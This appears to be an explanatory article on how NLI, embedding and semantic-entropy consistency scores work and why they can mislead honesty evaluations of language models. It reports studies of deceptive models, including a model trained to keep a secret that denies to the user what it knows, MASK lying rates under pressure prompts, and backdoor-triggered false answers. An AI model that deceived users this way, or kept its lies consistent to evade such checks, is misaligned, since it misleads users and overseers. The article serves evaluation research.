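# How automated consistency metrics can mislead honesty and self-consistency evaluations of language models

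## How NLI and embedding scores become a consistency score

A consistency score is a number that summarises how well a language model's answers agree with one another. To compute one, an evaluator asks the model the same question several times, compares the answers in pairs with an automatic tool, and combines the results. Researchers mostly use these scores to catch invented facts or to check that a chatbot stays in character. Some evaluators also treat them as evidence about honesty, though whether a model asserts what it believes is a different question from whether its answers agree.

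The comparison tool can be a classifier trained for the purpose, an embedding model, or another language model acting as judge. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, November 2026) lists all three as ways to decide whether two outputs mean the same thing, such as "10 cents" and the same amount written in dollars.

A made-up case shows how the tools differ. Suppose a user asks an assistant, in four separate conversations, whether it has preferences, and the assistant replies:

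- (a) "I have no preferences."
- (b) "I may have something like preferences."
- (c) "I prefer clear questions."
- (d) "I cannot tell whether I have preferences."

Only (a) and (c) directly contradict each other. Statement (b) contains a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment (here "may"). Statement (d) is about what the assistant can tell, so it leaves open whether the assistant has preferences. All four are self-referential text, meaning a model's statements about its own abilities, states, preferences or conduct.

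### Reading two texts together

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). With (c) as the premise, the hypothesis "I have at least one preference" is labelled entailment, (a) is labelled contradiction, and "I prefer short questions" is labelled neutral, because (c) implies nothing about length. Swapping the premise and hypothesis can change the label. "I have at least one preference" does not entail (c), since the preference could be for something else.

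An NLI judge is a classifier fine-tuned on text pairs that people have labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction, usually from SNLI and MultiNLI, and then used to score pairs of model outputs. In the usual set-up, described by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the classifier receives the two texts, the premise and the hypothesis, as one sequence with a special marker between them. Words in the premise can therefore affect how the network represents words in the hypothesis. The network produces one raw number per label, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1: $p_e$ for entailment, $p_n$ for neutrality and $p_c$ for contradiction.

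Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer before passing it to the classifier, because a short answer such as "Paris." is not a statement on its own and entails nothing.

### From pairs to a score

The most direct score is the non-contradiction probability. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, compare one original answer $y$ with $m$ further answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to the same prompt:

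$$\mathrm{NCP}(y) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{p_c(y, y_j) + p_c(y_j, y)}{2}$$

The classifier scores each pair of texts twice, once in each order. CVS Health's toolkit documentation, *Non-Contradiction Probability*, explains that an NLI classifier's output depends on which text comes first, and that averaging the two outputs corrects for this. A score of 1 means that the classifier found no contradiction in any pair.

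Here are some numbers for the four statements. They are invented to make the arithmetic easy and come from no actual classifier. (The cosines in the last column come into play further down.)

| Pair | $p_c$, first text as premise | $p_c$, second text as premise | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a), (b) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| (a), (c) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| (a), (d) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| (b), (c) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
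| (b), (d) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| (c), (d) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

With (a) as the original answer, the averages over the two orders are 0.45, 0.95 and 0.10, so the non-contradiction probability is their mean, 0.50. If (d) is the original answer, the same table gives 0.88. The score compares one answer with the others, so an evaluator who wants a score for the whole set has to average over all six pairs, which here gives 0.70.

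People also compute consistency from probabilities other than contradiction. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) sets out several options: the entailment probability $p_e$, the non-contradiction probability $1 - p_c$, and a "contrasted" entailment $p_e/(p_e + p_c)$, which leaves out the neutral label. The choice matters a good deal when most of the probability is on neutral. For example, a pair with $p_e = 0.02$, $p_n = 0.90$ and $p_c = 0.08$ has a consistency of 0.02 by the first formula, 0.92 by the second and 0.20 by the third.

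SelfCheckGPT, probably the best-known method of this family, leaves neutral out. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, wanted to detect false sentences in a model's output without looking anything up. Their idea was that a model which knows a fact will repeat it from sample to sample, while invented details will vary. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, drew 20 more samples for each at a high randomness setting, and checked every sentence of the first passage against every sample. In the NLI version of the method the sample is the premise and the sentence is the hypothesis, and the score for a sentence is the mean over the samples of

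$$\frac{p_c}{p_e + p_c}$$

so that a higher value means a more suspect sentence. The mostly neutral pair above contributes 0.80.

Later implementations differ in such details, so two papers can both report "SelfCheckGPT with NLI" but calculate it differently. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses a version that keeps the neutral label, under which the same pair contributes 0.08. It then gives the whole response the score of its worst sentence. A response whose three sentences average 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70 across the samples gets 0.70, whereas a plain mean would give 0.28.

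### The persona C-score

Research on chatbots with assigned personalities uses a cruder count. A persona is a handful of sentences such as "I like to play football", and the chatbot is supposed to talk as that person would. Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*, score an utterance $u$ against persona sentences $p_1, \dots, p_m$ like this:

$$C(u) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{NLI}(u, p_j)$$

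where NLI is +1 if the utterance entails the persona sentence, 0 if the two are independent and −1 if they contradict. Only the winning label counts, so a contradiction at 0.51 weighs as much as one at 0.99. Scores tend to be low, presumably because most remarks in a chat have nothing to do with most of the persona: in their experiment the human-written replies averaged 0.33, and the replies of their own best system 0.20.

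Jun and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, compare two utterances, each labeled against five persona sentences. The first, with labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, scores 1. The second, with labels 1, 1, 1, −1, 0, scores 2, even though it contradicts the persona once and the first never does. Jun and Lee therefore also report a contradiction ratio, the share of contradictions among non-neutral labels, which is 0% for the first utterance and 25% for the second.

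The direction of the comparison varies here too. Lin and colleagues define the score by whether the utterance entails the persona sentence. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) reverses this, using the persona sentence as the premise.

### Embeddings and cosine

An encoder never sees the two texts together. It reads one text and outputs a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

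$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two texts' embedding vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The measure gives a single number, which stays the same if the texts are swapped, and has no separate output for contradiction.

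*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) proposes the mean cosine over all pairs of $M$ sampled answers as a measure of agreement:

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)$$

The six invented cosines in the table average 0.71. Bouchard and Chauhan instead compare one original answer with each of the others, which gives 0.74 for (a). They then add 1 and halve the result to convert the −1 to 1 scale to a 0 to 1 scale, which turns 0.74 into 0.87. A reader who sees a cosine-based score of 0.87 therefore needs to know whether it has already been rescaled.

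Embedding scores are appealing partly because they take less computation than NLI scores. Twenty answers need 20 passes through an encoder, and calculating the cosines afterward takes very little computation. An NLI judge that scores every pair in both orders needs 380 passes.

### Semantic entropy

The scores so far average over pairs. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, sorts the answers into groups first. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each entails the other, which is a workable test for meaning the same thing. The procedure takes the answers in turn and compares each with one member of every existing cluster. If the classifier returns entailment in both directions, the answer joins that cluster, and if no cluster fits, it starts a new one. The score is then the entropy of the clusters, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

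$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers in cluster $c$.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of clustering answers by meaning with the question "What is the capital of France?". Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these give an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, so most of the original entropy came from differences in wording. To check the clustering, the researchers labelled 300 generated answers by hand for sameness of meaning. The classifier was right on 92.7% of them for a set of trivia questions and 95.5% for a set of questions about given passages.

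Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) brought the method to a wide audience with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

Many users have no access to the model's probabilities and count answers instead, so $p(c)$ is the fraction of samples in the cluster. Bouchard and Chauhan compute the entropy this way, divide it by its largest possible value (the logarithm of the number of answers) and subtract the result from 1, so that a higher score means more consistent answers. Ten samples that split nine to one between Paris and London have an entropy of 0.33 and a rescaled score of 0.86. Other variants replace the classifier; *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, forms the clusters from distances between embeddings and computes the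 entropy as before.

If the classifier finds no mutual entailment among the four statements about preferences, each answer forms its own cluster. The entropy is then ln 4 (about 1.39), the maximum for four answers, and the rescaled score is 0. The same answers had a mean cosine of 0.71 and a non-contradiction probability of 0.70 over all pairs. Entropy rises whenever answers differ in meaning, even if they are compatible, while non-contradiction probability falls only when the classifier detects conflict. For example, "I prefer clear questions" and "I prefer short questions" don't conflict, but they form two clusters.

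### LLM judges, and the classifiers still in use

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether two texts agree or conflict. In SelfCheckGPT's version, Manakul and colleagues gave a model one sample at a time as context and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the sample supported the sentence being tested. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the mean over the samples. If the model answers yes for 15 of 20 samples and no for the other 5, the sentence scores 0.25.

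The evaluator can ask an LLM judge for other things in the prompt. In their survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) describe this flexibility and the ability to give reasons for a score as the main advantages of LLM judges. Jun and Lee, for example, had GPT-4o rate whole dialogues from 1 to 5 for consistency with a persona, using a written description of each grade. GPT-4o gave so many dialogues a 5 that they added a line in capitals telling it to be strict.

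LLM judges have not replaced the older classifiers, and some papers use both. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, November 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge whether answers were correct, and microsoft/deberta-large-mnli to decide which answers meant the same. That classifier ("mnli" stands for MultiNLI) is from the same DeBERTa-large family that Kuhn and colleagues used in 2023. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, October 2026) used the same classifier to work out when a small model should pass a question to a larger one, and counted two answers as equivalent when the entailment probability exceeded 0.5 in both directions. The code example in the CVS Health documentation also uses it, and *OpenHalDet* defaults to a related classifier, roberta-large-mnli. How these classifiers behave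 therefore still matters, even to evaluators who would pick a newer judge themselves.

### Measuring a judge against people

People can test whether a judge detects contradictions only by reading the pairs themselves and comparing their findings with the judge's. Suppose people read 100 pairs of answers and find 20 contradictions, and a judge flags 24 pairs, 16 of them correctly.

The base rate is the share of pairs in the material that are true contradictions, here 20%. Sensitivity is the share of true contradictions that the judge flags, 16 out of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-contradictions that it leaves unflagged, 72 out of 80, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are true contradictions, 16 out of 24, or 67%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the judge, so it can change when the same judge scores new material.

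Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. In the example, the judge and the people agree on 88 pairs out of 100. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on about 66, so kappa is 0.65. Human annotators also disagree with each other. For SelfCheckGPT, two annotators labelled the same 201 sentences as accurate, slightly wrong or very wrong. Their kappa was 0.595, and it rose to 0.748 when the researchers merged the two wrong categories.

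All of these need a cut-off above which a score counts as a flag. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't need one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) uses AUROC to compare entailment models on questions about images. Semantic entropy reached 0.745 and 0.775 on two benchmarks when a small DeBERTa classifier did the clustering, and 0.765 and 0.786 when Qwen-7B, a general language model, did it.

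Researchers choose what counts as a positive case. Pishehvar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.871 for semantic entropy on school mathematics problems, where the positive cases are the small model's wrong answers. Liang and colleagues find that most work in the area also tests its scores against correctness. A high AUROC in this literature therefore usually means that a score detects wrong answers well, but the same score may not detect contradictions well.

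## What agreement between answers can show about honesty

Suppose an evaluator had a perfect contradiction detector, which flags every pair of conflicting answers and no others. Real judges make mistakes, but ignoring these mistakes shows how much a contradiction could reveal about honesty in the best case.

Speakers are honest if they assert what they believe, accurate if what they believe or assert is true, and consistent if their assertions fit together. Suppose someone asks three people for the capital of Australia, ten times each. Ann thinks it is Sydney and answers "Sydney" every time. Bob knows it is Canberra but wants the questioner to lose a quiz, so he also answers "Sydney" every time. Carla wants the questioner to lose too, but she wrongly thinks the capital is Sydney, so she answers "Canberra" every time. All three would get a perfect consistency score, even though Ann is honest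 and wrong, Bob is dishonest and wrong, and Carla is dishonest and accidentally right.

When two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. Both may be false, as when one answer gives Sydney as Australia's capital and the other gives Melbourne. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is false or whether the speaker believed it. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), for example, researchers asked several models the same questions ten times each, and two answers from Claude 4.7 disagreed about HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections. According to one answer, HTTPS guarantees both encryption and domain validation; in the other, it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or above for quality, and nothing about them suggests an attempt to mislead.

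### Four kinds of speaker

*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) reviews earlier experiments in which liars were as consistent as truth tellers, or more so. The usual explanation is that liars take care to repeat a prepared story, while truth tellers reconstruct the event from memory each time and make small errors. Masip and colleagues designed an interview to make repetition harder. Some participants committed a mock crime and then claimed to have been doing harmless tasks that other participants really had done. The interviewers asked about specific details, including trivial ones, demanded quick answers, and repeated the interview a week later without warning. This time the liars contradicted themselves more often than the truth tellers. Consistency alone classified about 70% of participants correctly, whereas the interviewers' judgments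 were right 54% of the time.

Most consistency scores ask a language model the same question repeatedly, which is about the easiest test a liar could face. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows what a consistent liar might look like. The researchers trained models at the UK's AI Security Institute to keep secrets, and one model's secret was a belief that the user is female. When a user asked that model about this directly, it reasoned that it knew the user's gender and should deny it, then told the user that it had no such information. If it gave the same denial ten times, its answers would agree perfectly. The belief showed when a user asked for a French translation of some sentences about a trip to a bakery, because the model chose feminine word forms. But the translation doesn't contradict the English denial, so even a perfect contradiction detector would flag nothing.

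People who change their minds can contradict themselves honestly, and a prompt can change what a language model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to give up this claim under normal circumstances. Gemini may have merely been obeying its system prompt, but they doubt this because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the prompt did change what Gemini believed about itself, then its answers "I am Gemini" in one conversation and "I am Qwen" in another are both sincere, even though they contradict each other.

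A model may contradict itself because it is uncertain and guessing. Suppose it gives its best guess each time, answering "Canberra" in 60% of samples and "Sydney" in 40%. Two samples then disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so a perfect contradiction detector flags nearly half of all pairs even though the model is hiding nothing. The model should arguably hedge these guesses, since stating them flatly overstates its confidence, but a count of contradictions can't distinguish a missing hedge from a lie.

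Speakers can also contradict themselves without lying when they play a role, as an actor does when he claims to be the Prince of Denmark on stage and a native of Leeds after the show. Language models readily take on roles, which causes problems even for lie detectors that read a model's internal states. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, to test whether these detectors would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many of the detectors strongly tracked something else, such as whether the model was complying with its instructions.

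### How far a contradiction should move an evaluator

Whether a contradiction counts as evidence of dishonesty depends on how much more often dishonest speakers contradict themselves than honest ones do. Write $D$ for a pair of answers in which the model was dishonest at least once, $H$ for a pair in which it was honest both times, and $C$ for a contradiction. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(H \mid C)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(C \mid H)}$$

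The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, a contradiction is not evidence about honesty either way. If it is below 1, a contradiction is evidence of honesty.

The numbers in the following table are invented. In every row, the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a pair is dishonest, and 8% of honest pairs contain a contradiction.

| Dishonest pairs with a contradiction | Likelihood ratio | Probability of dishonesty after a contradiction | Probability of dishonesty after no contradiction |
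|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 24% | 20% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 6% | 21% |
| 40% | 5 | 56% | 14% |

In the first row, dishonest pairs contain slightly more contradictions than honest ones, so finding a contradiction raises the probability of dishonesty only from 20% to about 24%. In the second row, liars keep their answers consistent, so a contradiction lowers that probability to about 6%, and an evaluator who treated it as a warning would be updating in the wrong direction. People who use consistency as a test of honesty presumably have the third row in mind.

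A contradiction can also raise the probability of dishonesty only so far. Even if every dishonest pair contained one, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.08 = 12.5, and the probability of dishonesty would rise to 76%. Collecting more pairs gives limited help, because ten contradictions about the same question probably share a cause. Making honest contradictions rarer would raise the limit more effectively, but that requires a different experimental design.

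### Comparing a statement with a belief

MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has such a design. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement $S$ that differs from the speaker's belief $B$, with the intent that the receiver accept $S$ as true. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has several steps:

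1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal.
2. In most kinds of example, neutral prompts ask the model about the same proposition three times, and for yes-or-no propositions two more questions approach it indirectly.
3. An LLM judge reads each response and extracts the value that it commits to. Ordinary code then compares the values.
4. If the pressured answer differs from the belief, the example counts as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree among themselves, MASK records "no belief" and counts no lie.

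MASK therefore uses contradictions in two opposite ways. If a model's neutral answers contradict each other, that is a reason not to call it dishonest, because it has no settled belief to misstate. Only a conflict between a pressured answer and a settled belief counts against the model. Ren and colleagues considered simply asking an LLM judge whether the statement and the belief agreed, but rejected this as unreliable. They labelled the judge's steps by hand for 150 examples, and the resulting verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

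Among the ten prominent models in the main comparison, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). But a low rate of lying doesn't always mean a model is honest. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1% of examples, the lowest rate in the full results, and was explicitly honest in only 13.9%. In the rest, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

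A stricter measure, Lying@10, counts an example as a lie if the model lies in any of ten runs of the same pressure prompt. GPT-4o's rate rises from 44.5% to 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%. Dividing 44.5 by 63.0 suggests that GPT-4o lied in about seven out of ten runs on the examples where it lied at all. If so, at least about half of the pairs of runs on those examples would consist of two lies. Two lies can agree with each other, and a score based only on contradictions between runs would count such pairs in the model's favor.

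Those figures are from early 2025, and newer models score much higher. MASK's honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 73.4%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of a more recent system card, gives 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

A model can also lie without contradicting its own reasoning. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests in which instructions pushed a model towards dishonest claims. The model's final statement matched the conclusion of its reasoning in about 98% of tasks, yet its normalized honesty score was 44.8%. A system prompt that made the model reason through set stages, acknowledging what it knew and where its instructions conflicted, raised the score to 56.8%.

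Smith and colleagues criticize MASK using an example in which the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a thriller-style scene that included descriptions of its ramrod posture. MASK would count this as a lie, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model took the prompt as a creative writing exercise. They also asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, and all but Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When told that it could stop role-playing, Gemini almost always returned to its own identity.

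Ren and colleagues tried to keep obvious fiction out of the dataset. They also report that when they asked GPT-4o a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure, its admissions of lying agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the model could recognise its statement as false, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because actors also know that their lines are false. MASK builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios and does not check for it in each response.

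A more recent paper, *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), explicitly requires evidence of intent. GPT-5-Nano labeled responses as deceptive or not, using a rubric under which a contradiction alone is not enough evidence of deception. The LLM judge has to identify who would be misled, what false belief the response would create or preserve, and what shows that this was deliberate. The rubric excludes ordinary errors, revisions made during reasoning, transparent fiction, and accidental mismatches between reasoning and answer, such as a typo or a mix-up of option labels. If the evidence doesn't clearly separate deception from an innocent explanation, the judge doesn't flag the response. The deception labels had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.916 when checked against human annotators.

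Asad and colleagues also asked each model how likely its own answer was to be true. In scenarios that tempted models to deceive without telling them to, low reported belief identified Qwen3-32B's deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.864 on two benchmarks. Because the method compares a claim with the model's own estimate of its truth, it can detect deception even when a model gives the same false answer every time. But it can miss false answers that the model rates as likely to be true. Some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a trigger appeared reported high belief in their false answers, averaging 0.844 in one case and 0.866 in another. Asad and colleagues write that these models behave as though they believe what they are saying.

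### What stable answers predict

There is a serious case for consistency as a sign of credibility, and some honesty benchmarks, such as BeHonest, count it as a dimension of honesty. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compare it to cross-examination: a witness who really knows something should stick to it when the lawyer changes the framing. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency or C3, puts an irrelevant sentence on the same topic in front of a question. For example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" comes before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. If $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of a model's answers to the question $x$, and $P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution with such sentences added, then

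$$C3 = 1 - \tilde{D}\big(P(Y \mid x),\, P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\tilde{D}$ is a distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers per question in each condition. The AUROCs below measure how well each method separated correct answers from incorrect ones, averaged over 16 models. Ordinary self-consistency means agreement between repeated answers to the unchanged question.

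| Benchmark | C3 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| Long-form facts (FActScore) | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| High school statistics (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 |

These results are good on most of the benchmarks, especially for a method that never looks up an answer. Research on human memory also links consistency with accuracy. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* cites an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice. Details that stayed the same were 95% accurate, compared with 49% for details that contradicted each other.

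But some wrong answers are very stable. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that models answered wrongly whatever sentence preceded the question, and they warn that a model can be consistent and still wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They found that as models in the Qwen and Llama families grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to 70 billion or more, inconsistent errors on science questions fell sharply, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

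Semantic entropy could not detect these errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54, around or below chance, for self-consistent ones. This is partly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues identified self-consistent errors with the same mutual entailment test that semantic entropy uses, so these errors were bound to get low scores. The definition doesn't determine how many such errors there are, though, and their numbers suggest that consistency checks miss a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. A second model can help, since Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

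More consistent models are also not necessarily safer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten frontier models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. For instance, a model would rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. This is compatible with the C3 results, because Wu and colleagues mainly ask which answers are likely to be right, not which models are more prone to certain mistakes. A model's more consistent answers can be more accurate than its other answers even if the most consistent model is not the best one.

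None of these experiments tested for lying. The benchmarks gave the models no evident reason to deceive, so the wrong answers were presumably mistakes, and an AUROC of 0.917 for finding arithmetic mistakes does not show how C3 would rank lies. Stable answers under neutral conditions can support the claim that a model has a settled belief, and MASK relies on this stability before classifying any answer as a lie. The evaluator still needs a second measurement, taken when the model has some reason to say something else.

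### Consistency in self-reports

Evaluators can look up the answer to a trivia question, but they usually can't look up whether a model has described its own states or preferences correctly, so consistency is a more tempting test there. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, argue that consistency should be a minimum requirement for such self-reports. If a model answers "No" to "Can you feel pain?" and "Yes" to "Are you able to feel pain?", its answers are poor evidence about whether it feels pain. The same is true if its answer changes when someone runs the same prompt again.

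Inconsistency makes self-reports less useful as evidence, but it leaves open the question they were meant to answer. Perez and Long imagine a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain". The parrot may well feel pain, but people would have to find out some other way.

Passing the test is weak evidence too. Perez and Long point out that developers can train a model to give self-reports that match the developers' own opinions about AI consciousness. With enough of this training, a model would give the same answer every time, whether or not it was true. Perez and Long suggest comparing many variants of a model, such as variants trained on their examples in a different order. If a wide class of models gave similar answers, each model's answer would be more credible.

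They also describe two complications. First, a model's states might really vary with context. If it has some state while writing a poem but not while simulating a calculator, its reports could contradict each other and all be true. Second, reliability might vary with the prompt. A model told to be truthful may give better reports than the same model told to be disingenuous, and the disagreement would be little reason to discount the reports it gave when told to be truthful. In either case, a contradiction between two personas is weaker evidence against the model's reports than a contradiction between two samples from the same prompt. An evaluator who averages both kinds of contradiction into a single consistency score loses this distinction.

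## How NLI training data were labelled, and the shortcuts in them

An NLI judge learns what counts as a contradiction from labelled pairs of texts, so what it flags depends on how the people who labelled those pairs understood the term and on any accidental patterns in their writing. Most NLI judges in use learned from two datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and researchers have audited both.

### What the crowd workers had to write

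SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, was built from photo captions. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, recruited about 2,500 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones, which became the hypotheses: one that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one, since the dogs cannot be both running and sitting. The dataset has 570,152 pairs. Four more people labelled each pair in about a tenth of the dataset, and all four agreed with the original writer's label on 58.3% of those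 pairs.

SNLI follows the rule that both sentences in a pair describe the same event, which seems natural when both are supposed to be captions for one photo. The rule matters for pairs like "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic", which conflict if they are about the same boat but are compatible if there were two boats. Bowman and colleagues wanted a single rule for all such cases, but saw that either choice has strange results. If annotators never assume a shared event, almost the only contradictions left involve sweeping general claims. Always assuming one means that a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about what somebody had for lunch, because no single event is both.

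*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes MultiNLI, a dataset of 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten kinds of American English, including phone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction, and it has no photos. For a contradiction, workers had to write a sentence that was "definitely incorrect about the situation or event in the line". Williams and colleagues had reason to worry that people would disagree about what counts as the same event in more abstract writing, and were surprised that this was not a major problem. The share of unanimous pairs, 58.2%, was almost the same as for SNLI.

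That agreement shows that the workers shared a convention, but not that the convention suits other uses of the label. One MultiNLI premise, from a recorded conversation, is "Met my first girlfriend that way." The hypothesis is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", and the official label is contradiction. The label makes sense only if the same person is speaking in both sentences and "later" refers to the same occasion. Workers could assume this because they had written the second sentence as a comment on the first.

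### One road or two?

Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, call this convention reference determinacy, meaning that labelling assumes the premise and hypothesis describe the same people, things and events. In their example from SNLI, the premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators chose contradiction. This is reasonable if both sentences describe one scene, because a road with a crowd beside it is not lonely. But someone who read the two sentences in different newspapers would see no conflict and would naturally label the pair neutral.

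A classifier trained only on such pairs gets little practice at noticing that two texts are about different things. To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues built a test set, RefNLI, in four steps:

1. They took factual claims from FEVER and VitaminC, two datasets for automatic fact-checking.
2. For each claim, a keyword search retrieved ten passages from Wikipedia.
3. A widely used NLI judge, a RoBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets, compared the claim with every sentence in those passages. Chen and colleagues kept only sentences from the wrong Wikipedia page that the judge had nevertheless labelled as entailment or contradiction.
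4. They drew a random sample of these and labelled the pairs themselves, adding a fourth label, "ambiguous", for pairs whose correct label depends on an unclear reference.

Of the 1,143 pairs, 905 were neutral, 66 were contradictions, 37 were entailments and 135 were ambiguous. In one neutral pair, the claim is that Wales has a large region rich in coal, while the Wikipedia sentence reports deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place. The RoBERTa judge had labelled this pair a contradiction. In one ambiguous pair, the claim is that Sabbir Khan debuted as a director in 2001, while the retrieved sentence gives 2009 as the year of "his" debut without naming the person.

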